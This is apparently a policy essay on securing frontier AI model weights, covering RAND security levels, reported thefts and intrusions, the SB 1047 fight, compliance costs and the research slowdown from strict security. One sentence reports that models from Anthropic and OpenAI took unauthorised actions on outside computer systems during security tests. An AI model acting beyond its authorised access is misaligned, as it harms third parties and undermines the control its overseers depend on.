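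Anthropic has also tested a more extreme measure, isolated networks. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it planned to finish the first phase of a study by 15 May 2026, then moved the date to 30 September so that staff could focus on general improvements. It said at the time that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not focused on the physical security they would require.

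### Estimates of current security

In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Ladish directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team. He accepted that labs have real incentives to protect valuable property, and thought these might get them to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. This was an informed opinion rather than the result of an audit, and it is now old for an industry that changes this quickly.

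Anthropic's statements since then fit his forecast fairly well. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to protect against criminal groups, political hackers and corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. Its admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering, but its claim about its rivals is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect their systems and looks better if nobody else has done more.

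Anthropic also gave three reasons the gap may grow. Labs keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more ways in. AI models may improve attackers' abilities faster than labs can improve their defences. And when a lab makes it harder to misuse or copy its model through the normal service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

SL5 is further away. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks it isn't currently possible. Ladish, citing RAND's work, said that some of the necessary research might take up to five years. If so, a legal order to reach SL5 at once would fail however severe the penalty, though incentives still affect how soon someone funds the research.

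Mitch and colleagues rated how much protection four ways of governing lab security would achieve, and put self-regulation lowest and government-enforced standards highest. They based the ratings on interviews and on seven compliance schemes in American industries, so these too are predictions rather than measurements of what labs have done.

### Known thefts and intrusions

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known losses mostly involve ideas, hardware designs and unauthorised use of a model, and several began with people the developer had given some access to.

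In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024. Customers and investors who might have demanded better security therefore did not know about it for more than a year.

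Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying the company's confidential files in May 2022 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors initially counted more than 500 files, which described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. Ding pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. Google discovered the extent of the copying only at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

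The Ding case is a problem for the self-interest claim because Google had strong commercial reasons to protect these designs and plenty of money to do so. It also shows that a single theft can be both commercial and for a state. Ding was building his own company, but economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

The most serious known case of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg article of 21 April, reported that a small group that collects information about unreleased models gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found where the model was running by combining that person's credentials with details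 from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies workers for AI training. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove they had access. Fortune (2026) reported that the group used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident, also in April, in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a digital key to several models. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to the report, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. The two accounts may describe the same episode, but they differ on how the intruders got in.

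Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of weights, because the developer can cut it off. Still, the intruders seem to have needed little skill to reach a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Contractors are also a known weakness in defending against states. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter, whose designs China obtained partly by breaking into less secure companies working on it. Both irreversible leaks that RAND identified in 2024, of models from Meta and Mistral, also involved outsiders who had received copies.

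A lab may have to monitor many people with access to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside firms, not Anthropic, vetted them.

In the incidents that drew the most attention in the summer of 2026, models built by Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during security tests. None of these incidents involved theft.

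### Security work without a legal order

The free-market side can point to considerable security work that labs have done voluntarily. Ladish recalls that in 2022 Anthropic's security team had two people, both working part time. By February 2024 it had a few dozen, and the company planned to double that number soon. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 four months before California enacted SB 53 and more than a year before the EU could enforce its own rules.

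OpenAI also tightened its security in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. It limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, kept some technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless staff had approved them. These measures go beyond ordinary office security, and some resemble the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for research ideas.

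In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It was already reviewing that summer's incidents, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic says it also expanded its monitoring, hardened the systems on which it trains and tests models, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. No regulator had ordered the reassignment, which was expensive because it took engineers away from products that bring in revenue.

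The number doesn't measure how much better protected the weights became. The engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, which paying customers value directly, and some of the new controls are meant to stop a model from attacking others rather than to stop a thief from copying it. The lab in the earlier illustration, which spent $90 million when society needed it to spend $490 million, could also have truthfully announced a large security programme.

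### Commercial interest, regulation and public pressure

Labs hardly need a law to make them do part of this work, because they already have a commercial interest in protecting themselves against competitors that can take their customers. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, which OpenAI accused it of building partly from the outputs of OpenAI's own models. Anthropic has developed defences against the same practice, known as distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. One defence summarises some of the model's visible working, which makes it less useful for training.

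But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that work on the company's public safety goals, which include security, sometimes requires sacrifices and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic publishes these goals partly to get its own departments to cooperate on them, and it credits the policy with having done this for its ASL-3 protections. If profit alone had been enough to produce those protections, the company would have had less need for a public promise.

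The prospect of regulation probably matters too, though its effect is hard to isolate. The labs made their 2023 promises at the government's request, when legislation was a possibility. Williams and Freund note that the labs' voluntary frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, so the labs also helped shape their own legal obligations. Fear of regulation doesn't fit Anthropic's recent conduct very well, since in June 2026 the company proposed binding federal duties for frontier developers (Anthropic 2026). It may have wanted its rivals to bear the same costs, or it may have thought the rules necessary.

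Public pressure was strongest in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and on 10 August Representative Greg Casar led members of Congress in demanding information. Casar's office later listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether it could confirm that there had been no other incidents. The reassignment of engineers came in the same month. Customers, legislators and Anthropic's own staff all had reason to be alarmed at that point, so the timing can't show which of them led the company to act.

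Labs' reasons for securing themselves affect the case against a mandate. If they do it out of commercial interest, they should continue when Congress loses interest, at least against thieves who threaten revenue. If they do it partly to avoid legislation or to satisfy angry legislators, their efforts depend on a credible threat of regulation. Opponents of a mandate who removed that threat would then weaken the voluntary security they cite as a reason not to regulate.

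### Undetected theft and outside checks

No state theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, and opponents of a mandate may take this as a sign that labs' security is good enough. That would be reasonable if thefts usually became public, but Ladish argues that most state intrusions never do. As evidence, Ladish cites leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency, which contain many names that don't appear in any public report of a breach.

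The lack of public reports that states have stolen frontier weights may be only weak evidence that they haven't. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that states have stolen weights three times or not at all, and that each theft has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. All three thefts would stay hidden about 73 per cent of the time, so hearing of none should raise that person's confidence that there were none from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent. If each theft had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, that confidence should rise to 89 per cent. Nobody knows the true detection rate, and the lack of reports is also compatible with Andreessen's assumption that China already takes what American labs produce.

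Labs can also fail to notice their own mistakes. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that its filters against biological weapons were off for its feedback contractors. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. This was a failure to control how people used the model, not a theft, but it shows that a lab can sincerely report that a protection is working when it isn't.

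Outsiders can check very little of this. In its August report, Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights but blacked out the caveats to six, without saying which six. It commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the reviewers don't judge whether the results were adequate. It must seek a full external review of a risk report if the report covers models above a very high threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 it has also had to arrange a review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Before the trust had that power, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

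Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a lab's weaknesses would help thieves. But it also means that a poorly protected lab can publish much the same description of its security as a well-protected one. A government inspector or private auditor with confidential access could tell the two apart without publishing the details.

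## Compliance costs and the advantage of large firms

Some critics argue that a mandate would entrench the leading labs. Security rules carry fixed costs, such as audits and specialist staff, that a company must pay whatever its size. These costs take a bigger share of a small company's money, so fewer small companies enter the market or survive in it. In the critics' account, large companies see this and lobby for the rules, which leads to regulatory capture, where regulated firms steer a regulator so that its rules serve them.

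No step in this argument guarantees the next. A rule could burden small firms more than large ones without driving any of them out of the market, or it could drive them out even if no large firm had asked for it. The argument also assumes that the rule applies to small firms, but most proposals for frontier AI exempt them.

### The case for Little Tech

The venture capital firm a16z has accused large firms of using security in this way. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board of 22 members to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. In a *Wall Street Journal* article soon afterwards, a16z complained that no member represented a startup and that the smallest organisation on the board was worth around $1 billion. It wrote that large companies wanted regulation whose "true purpose" was "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive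 startups".

a16z's historical example was Microsoft, which in the 1990s and early 2000s often questioned the security of open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone may read and modify. Its main target was the Linux operating system. Steve Ballmer, later Microsoft's former chief executive, asked why code written "by some hacker in China" should have a better pedigree than code written under a company's control.

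The Linux example shows that a dominant firm can use security as a sales argument against a cheaper rival, but not that a security rule protected such a firm. Microsoft never got a law against Linux, and a16z credits the open-source community with pushing back successfully. The article discussed the advisory board and rules for open models, not the protection of secret weights from theft. A duty to protect secret weights would not affect developers who publish theirs, unless the law also banned publication. By November 2024, a16z and Microsoft were setting out their policy views together in Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024).

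In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) didn't discuss lab security, but they extended the charge to the whole economy. They argued that startups that become dominant "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers can't satisfy. As evidence, they cited fifty years of weak productivity growth and the rising price of health care, education and housing, all of which have many other possible causes.

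Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, told Lawfare that large and small companies don't bear compliance costs "in the same way". Before joining a16z, he spent more than eight years at Meta and then directed university policy centres. On the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he admitted that the burden on startups had been "a theory that we had" in his academic work rather than something he knew intimately. At a16z, he met companies that might not have a general counsel.

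The security engineer Niels Provos applied the argument to frontier labs in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026), a reply to Anthropic's 2026 proposal for binding federal duties. The proposal would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Provos argued that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. If the law made these a condition of releasing a model, he wrote, Anthropic would have little more to buy, while a challenger would have to put all of them in place.

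Provos's reasoning about permission to release models also applies to security. A mandate costs a company only what it wouldn't otherwise have spent. A law modelled on Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections would cost Anthropic almost nothing extra, even if they had been very expensive to build.

However, the rivals Provos most wants to protect are cheap open-weight models, and a duty to guard weights would help them. He compares GLM 5.2, an open-weight model whose developer charges $1.40 per million input tokens, with Anthropic's Fable 5, which costs $10. A security mandate would raise the cost of the closed model without affecting the open one.

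### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how a rule can attract both moral and commercial support. Baptists favoured laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for them in public. The two groups didn't need to cooperate, or even to know that they supported the same laws.

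McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, published by a16z, applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" argument to AI and credits Andreessen with doing so earlier. In McCune's version, the Baptists are idealists in advocacy groups who believe they are protecting the public, and the bootleggers are opportunists who know they are protecting their market share. If the argument were applied to lab security, the Baptists would be people who fear Chinese espionage and the bootleggers would be the leading labs.

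Yandle's theory helps explain who supports a rule and why its details suit them, but not whether the rule is worth having. If a stolen model would cost outsiders tens of billions of dollars, that loss is just as large when a big lab profits from the rule that prevents it. The theory is more useful as a reason to check a proposal's details, especially whether it requires what the leading labs already do rather than equally good methods that a newcomer could afford.

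The opponents also have a conflict of interest. In 2024 a16z managed investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, and *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, published in Tech Policy Press, argued that government protection of consumers could hurt that portfolio. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who led much of the firm's campaign against California's SB 1047, acknowledged the conflict: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*).

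A large lab could gain from a security mandate that reduced competition only slightly. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in revenue pays $50 million a year to comply, and earns 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales. It comes out ahead if the mandate saves it more than $100 million in sales, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue, that rivals would otherwise have taken. The motive is therefore plausible, but almost any fixed cost would create it, and what large firms have lobbied for is better evidence of whether they act on it.

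### The burden at different sizes

If every company had to pay the same $50 million, the cost would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for the lab with $50 billion in revenue and 50 per cent for a startup with $100 million. Few startups could bear that for long. This assumes that a small company needs to spend as much on security as a large one. The last two columns of the table instead assume a fixed cost of $10 million plus 0.08 per cent of revenue.

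| Annual revenue | Share taken by a flat $50 million | Mixed cost | Share taken by the mixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | $10.1 million | 10.1% |
| $500 million | 10% | $10.4 million | 2.1% |
| $5 billion | 1% | $14 million | 0.28% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | $50 million | 0.1% |

As a share of revenue, the startup still pays a hundred times what the large lab does, but investors might cover a cost of 10 per cent for a few years.

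Some security costs are fixed, while others grow with the company. Software that lets researchers use weights without copying them costs about the same to write for fifty people as for five thousand. Background checks, guards and tracking the devices that hold a copy of the weights all cost more as a company grows. A startup may also be able to rent computers from a cloud company that has already built secure facilities. Microsoft says it builds AI infrastructure that only a company of its size can afford and makes it available to startups. Renting spreads the fixed cost over many customers, but it also makes startups more dependent on the large technology firms that Andreessen and Horowitz want them to challenge.

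Measuring security costs against revenue can also exaggerate the burden. A young lab that trains frontier models is funded mainly by investors. If it has $100 million in sales and $2 billion to spend this year, a $50 million security bill equals half its sales but 2.5 per cent of its budget.

The argument that compliance costs favor large firms gets stronger as the required level of security rises, because a lab would need much of what SL5 calls for before it could protect even one model. A disclosure requirement should cost far less. Even so, a16z, objecting to transparency rules in general, told Axios in 2025 that disclosure mandates would impose "extraordinarily expensive" compliance burdens on startups.

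### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before they began to train a covered model. The protections had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, and to be appropriate to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats". The security industry uses that term for skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for states, who try to establish themselves inside a network.

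The bill therefore went further than SB 53, which lets a company choose its own level of protection. It required yearly outside audits from 2026. A developer had to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The penalty applied only when a violation caused harm or theft or put public safety in imminent danger.

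The bill covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered companies that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

One provision would have favoured established labs. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how its safety and security protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. The leading labs' practices would then have helped set the standard for newcomers, much as Provos fears.

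Opponents said very little about the cybersecurity duty. In a fourteen-page letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) mentioned it once, in a list of obligations that it called "expensive and burdensome", especially for new startups. The list also included testing procedures, annual reviews and an auditor, and a16z didn't estimate the cost of any item. Most of the letter dealt with the thresholds, liability, vague definitions, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and open-source models. a16z predicted that the bill would concentrate the market while discussing a requirement to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. It wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while startups would have to hire outside counsel.

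Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, called SB 1047 a "regressive tax on AI innovation" and "blatant regulatory capture". His main objection in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) was to the effort of working out what counts as a training cost. He also wanted legislators to put AI security ahead of AI safety, but by security he meant defences against people who use AI for phishing and deepfakes, not the protection of model weights.

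The campaign against California's SB 1047 offers almost no direct evidence about what it would cost a startup to secure its model weights, because opponents mainly objected to other parts of the bill. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter that about 140 AI startups signed. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024), the letter objected to liability for other people's misuse of a model, the perjury penalty and the shutdown requirement. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which free-market groups signed, objected mainly that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Casado later called SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills before American legislatures because of its developer liability.

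Supporters of SB 1047 replied that startups weren't covered. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) said that models above the $100 million threshold came from "only large labs, not startups", and that these labs had already promised to do the required safety testing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the bill's requirements as "not onerous". A website run by supporters, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, listed cybersecurity among the "basic precautions" that developers of such large models should take.

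a16z answered that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups routinely had higher training costs. Its evidence was that several of its companies had raised more than $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, and a startup might spread the money it raises over several models and several years. a16z had a better point about fine-tuning, which had no minimum cost in the version it was criticising. By the time the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, it had added the $10 million floor and removed the perjury penalty.

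Most of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, though one would expect them to have supported an attempt at regulatory capture. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters against the bill from Meta and Google, and Lovely's *Lies and deception* describes a later one from OpenAI. In its own letter, a16z claimed "open pushback" from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem", which is hard to reconcile with Midha's charge of capture. However, Elon Musk, who owned a frontier lab, supported the bill, and Anthropic said after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

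Large firms may have opposed the liability provisions but been content with the security duty, or they may have wanted a federal law they could shape. Neither explanation would make their opposition evidence of capture. Anthropic's later federal proposal fits Yandle's theory better, because it came from a leading lab and resembled the lab's existing practices.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He therefore saw the exemption for small developers, which supporters had offered as their main concession, as part of the problem. The burden on startups was not his reason for the veto, and he didn't mention the cybersecurity duty.

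### Evidence from other rules

Some of the best evidence that compliance can help large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services like advertising and visitor statistics. In the short run, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated on a standard index, and Google and Facebook gained market share.

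Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of fixed costs. Websites could get into legal trouble over what their suppliers did with personal data, so they had a reason to keep the best-known suppliers even if small ones could afford to comply. Business customers could similarly favor large AI labs if they took a security certificate as a sign of quality and small labs were slower to get one. But a bank that buys access to a model wouldn't normally be liable if spies stole the model's weights.

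A second study of the GDPR, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It found that the regulation led about a third of them to leave and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. The effect is large, but the GDPR applied even to tiny developers and restricted the personal data many apps used to make money. A duty to guard model weights wouldn't restrict what a lab sells, and if it applied only to frontier labs, it would cover very few companies.

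American defence contracting has security rules more like those a lab might face. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), many contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information need Level 2 certification, which requires an outside assessment every three years. The Defense Department estimated in 2024 that each assessment cycle would cost a small company about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. Spread over three years, that is 0.7 per cent of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of $5 million and less than a thousandth of 1 per cent for one with $5 billion. The cost of assessment is therefore almost exactly the kind of fixed cost described in a16z's argument.

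For Level 3, by contrast, which is meant to resist advanced persistent threats, the department estimated that a small company would spend about $2.7 million on initial engineering and $490,000 a year after that, while a larger company would spend about $21 million and $4.1 million a year. The larger company would pay roughly eight times as much, presumably because it has more systems to protect. This suggests that much of the cost of strong security grows with the company, though the small firm is still at a disadvantage because a larger contractor's revenue may be hundreds of times greater.

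All these figures are official forecasts rather than measurements. The Level 2 estimate also leaves out the cost of the protections themselves, because contracts had required them since 2017. A company with none of them in place would pay more than the estimate.

Evidence that such rules drive small firms away is weaker. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43 per cent between 2011 and 2020, although the Department of Defense spent more with small businesses overall. Cybersecurity clauses may have contributed, but the department was also buying more through large consolidated contracts. It began phasing in CMMC only in November 2025.

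The traditional route through FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, requires a company to have an agency sponsor its application, which is difficult for a startup without government customers. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that estimated costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and that agencies didn't track them consistently. The records are too poor to show how many small providers the programme has kept out. Suppliers can avoid both FedRAMP and CMMC by not selling to the government, but a lab couldn't opt out of a general mandate.

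McCune offers banking as another precedent. More than a thousand small community banks have closed since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010, while the biggest banks have grown. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, largely through mergers, so the closures alone don't show what effect the law had.

This evidence supports the claim that audits and paperwork burden small firms more than large ones. It gives less support to the claim that a security duty would shut many small firms out, and almost none to the claim that large firms obtained the rules for that purpose.

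### Exemptions and moving thresholds

Legislators could protect small developers by exempting them. Under a $500 million revenue threshold like the one in SB 53, the startup with $100 million in revenue would pay nothing. But a company that reached the threshold would owe the full $50 million, or 10 per cent of its revenue. If its profit before security costs were 20 per cent of revenue, crossing the threshold would cut its profit from about $100 million to $50 million. It wouldn't earn $100 million again until its revenue reached $750 million, so it might delay growing or sell itself to a larger firm. Legislators could make the increase more gradual by phasing in the duty over several years or by requiring more as a company grows.

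A more serious objection, which both a16z and Midha raised against SB 1047, is that thresholds shift after legislators set them. Midha argued that as methods improve, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations will match today's best models, so the bill would "quickly expand" to cover small developers. Better methods would have the opposite effect, because a startup that can match today's best model with a tenth of the computing power falls further below the threshold. They would leave more dangerous models outside the rule, which was Newsom's complaint.

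Cheaper computing can push more companies over a threshold based only on the number of operations. a16z pointed out that American export controls in the 1990s set the threshold for a "supercomputer" so low that a modern phone would qualify. SB 1047 largely prevented this problem by also requiring that training cost more than $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price of computing halves in two years, the same training run will cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. A developer would still have to spend over $100 million, adjusted for inflation, to be covered.

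a16z also worried that officials would have too much discretion to reset the thresholds from 2027. They could have changed the number of operations, but the committee's analysis noted that only the legislature could change the $100 million floor. A later legislature might have lowered it, of course, and no statute can rule that out.

Provos makes a related criticism of Anthropic's federal proposal, which would eventually replace the threshold for computing power with a test of what a model can do. "The perimeter expands by design," he writes. He's right that more developers would cross a fixed capability line as the technology spreads. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast similar growth under fixed computing thresholds, with between 45 and 148 models exceeding 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. They expected a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest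 training run so far to catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The EU's code of practice already has a moving threshold.

Very few startups train models anywhere near these thresholds. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered any model then in use. Two months later a16z could name only three models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, that had passed even the lower threshold for fine-tuning. The firm has met thousands of startups that build applications on open models, but those companies would have no frontier weights of their own to protect.

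Competition, though, depends more on the few startups that try to reach the frontier than on the thousands that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic were startups until recently. Their next challenger may be a company like Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, which a16z has backed and which each raised at least $1 billion before they had much to sell. A yearly cost of $50 million wouldn't keep such a company out, but SL5 might if it required several hundred million dollars of facilities before training could begin. A revenue threshold would exempt the company while it had few customers, but Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending could include it.

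An exemption based on revenue protects competition but undermines the mandate's purpose, because the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do, not on its owner's sales. If an exempt startup with weak security trains a model as capable as the leading labs', a foreign state can steal that model instead of targeting the labs that complied. An exemption for less capable models avoids this problem, but it gives no relief to a startup that catches up.

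## What strict security costs in research speed

Guards and audits cost money, but some security measures also take up research time. Researchers wait for approval, give up familiar tools and can't discuss problems with colleagues on other teams. Accelerationists object to delay on moral grounds, because they think slower AI progress leads to more deaths and less growth. They also object on strategic grounds, because a slower American lab may lose its lead to China. The strength of both objections depends on how long the delay would be, which people have only guessed at so far.

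### How security slows a lab

RAND's scale requires approval by several people at SL3, SL4 and SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues devised a separate scale for research ideas, which adds further restrictions.

| Source of delay | SL4 for weights | SL5 for weights | Levels 4 and 5 for research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network | Work on the most protected ideas only in isolated, approved facilities (level 5) |
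| Limits on outside software | Only approved applications | Only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable supplier | No AI coding assistants that run elsewhere (level 4) |
| Approval by two people | Carried over from SL3 | Supervised access for everyone | Two people or a team needed to reach the most sensitive ideas (level 4) |
| Vetting | Advanced insider-threat programme; occasional integrity tests | Protection equal to that for top secret intelligence | Staff report relationships (level 4); cleared staff only (level 5) |
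| Separated teams | Secrecy about the security system itself | Rules like those for compartmented intelligence | Encryption between compartments (level 4); nobody works in two (level 5) |

Programmers normally write a few lines of code, run them, look at the result and try again. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted by a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, would not allow this in work that has direct access to the most sensitive weights. It puts those weights in sealed enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and requires every program to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there. The rule also covers interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, so it would slow some safety work.

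New data would also be delayed, because under the draft all outside data goes through automated screening in a separate area and people review anything flagged. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves are made on encrypted disks or other physical media. The task force concedes that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

Outside software is a problem because AI researchers use many programs that strangers wrote. A lab could write its own replacements, but that would take engineers away from research, and the new programs would have fewer users to find their flaws. The ban on remote coding assistants should hurt a frontier lab less than other companies, since it can run its own model inside the isolated network.

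Approval by a second person may take minutes or days. Suppose a team needs four days to run an experiment and study the result, and approval adds a fifth. In 260 working days it completes 52 experiments instead of 65, or 20 per cent fewer. The loss is smaller if the team can prepare the next experiment while it waits. The loss is also smaller if the lab is short of chips rather than researchers' time, because another team can use the chips in the meantime.

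Separating teams causes delays that are harder to see, because someone with an idea for faster training may spend a month on it without learning that another team has already tried it and failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on one person working in two compartments particularly difficult for AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Their level 4 allows remote work only from approved fixed locations, and level 5 might involve living quarters on site. But they note that a lab could aim for level 4 protection for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

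Vetting slows hiring and may shrink the pool of candidates. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's leaders, said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that an extremely high proportion of its technical staff aren't US citizens. Her figures were informal, and the one she gave for a single lab concerned ethnicity, not citizenship. She wanted a new vetting system open to foreigners willing to work for the American side. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to remote data centres in the desert.

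The task force's draft has five vetting tiers. Only people in the top tier could enter a protected area without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Every terminal on the isolated network would be in a protected area, so these rules would affect ordinary researchers as well as the people who look after the weights.

A lab can reduce some of these slowdowns through better design. RAND thought that software that lets people use the weights without copying them could greatly ease the conflict between security and giving many people access. The task force would keep the strictest rules for the enclaves and let researchers try out untested code in confined parts of the wider network.

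### Missing parts of SL5

SL5 was out of reach in 2024 partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. RAND called for an AI version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds encryption keys. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, described the aim as hardware that can decrypt and use a model's weights without letting the decrypted weights out.

RAND said it had avoided measures that needed novel research or might be impossible, so the missing parts were mainly engineering problems. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, was under development, but RAND judged that it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

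Some gaps in hardware security remained in March 2026. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips still depended on a separate processor, and makers of commercial chips didn't claim to protect against physical attacks. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a lab could keep running its models for users at all under SL5.

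The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also proposes a national effort to reach it. If a lab builds the facilities and develops the hardware in advance, its researchers can work at close to normal speed until it activates the strict rules. A law that required SL5 before the equipment existed would be much more disruptive, since a lab might have to shut down its best model to comply.

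### Guesses about the slowdown

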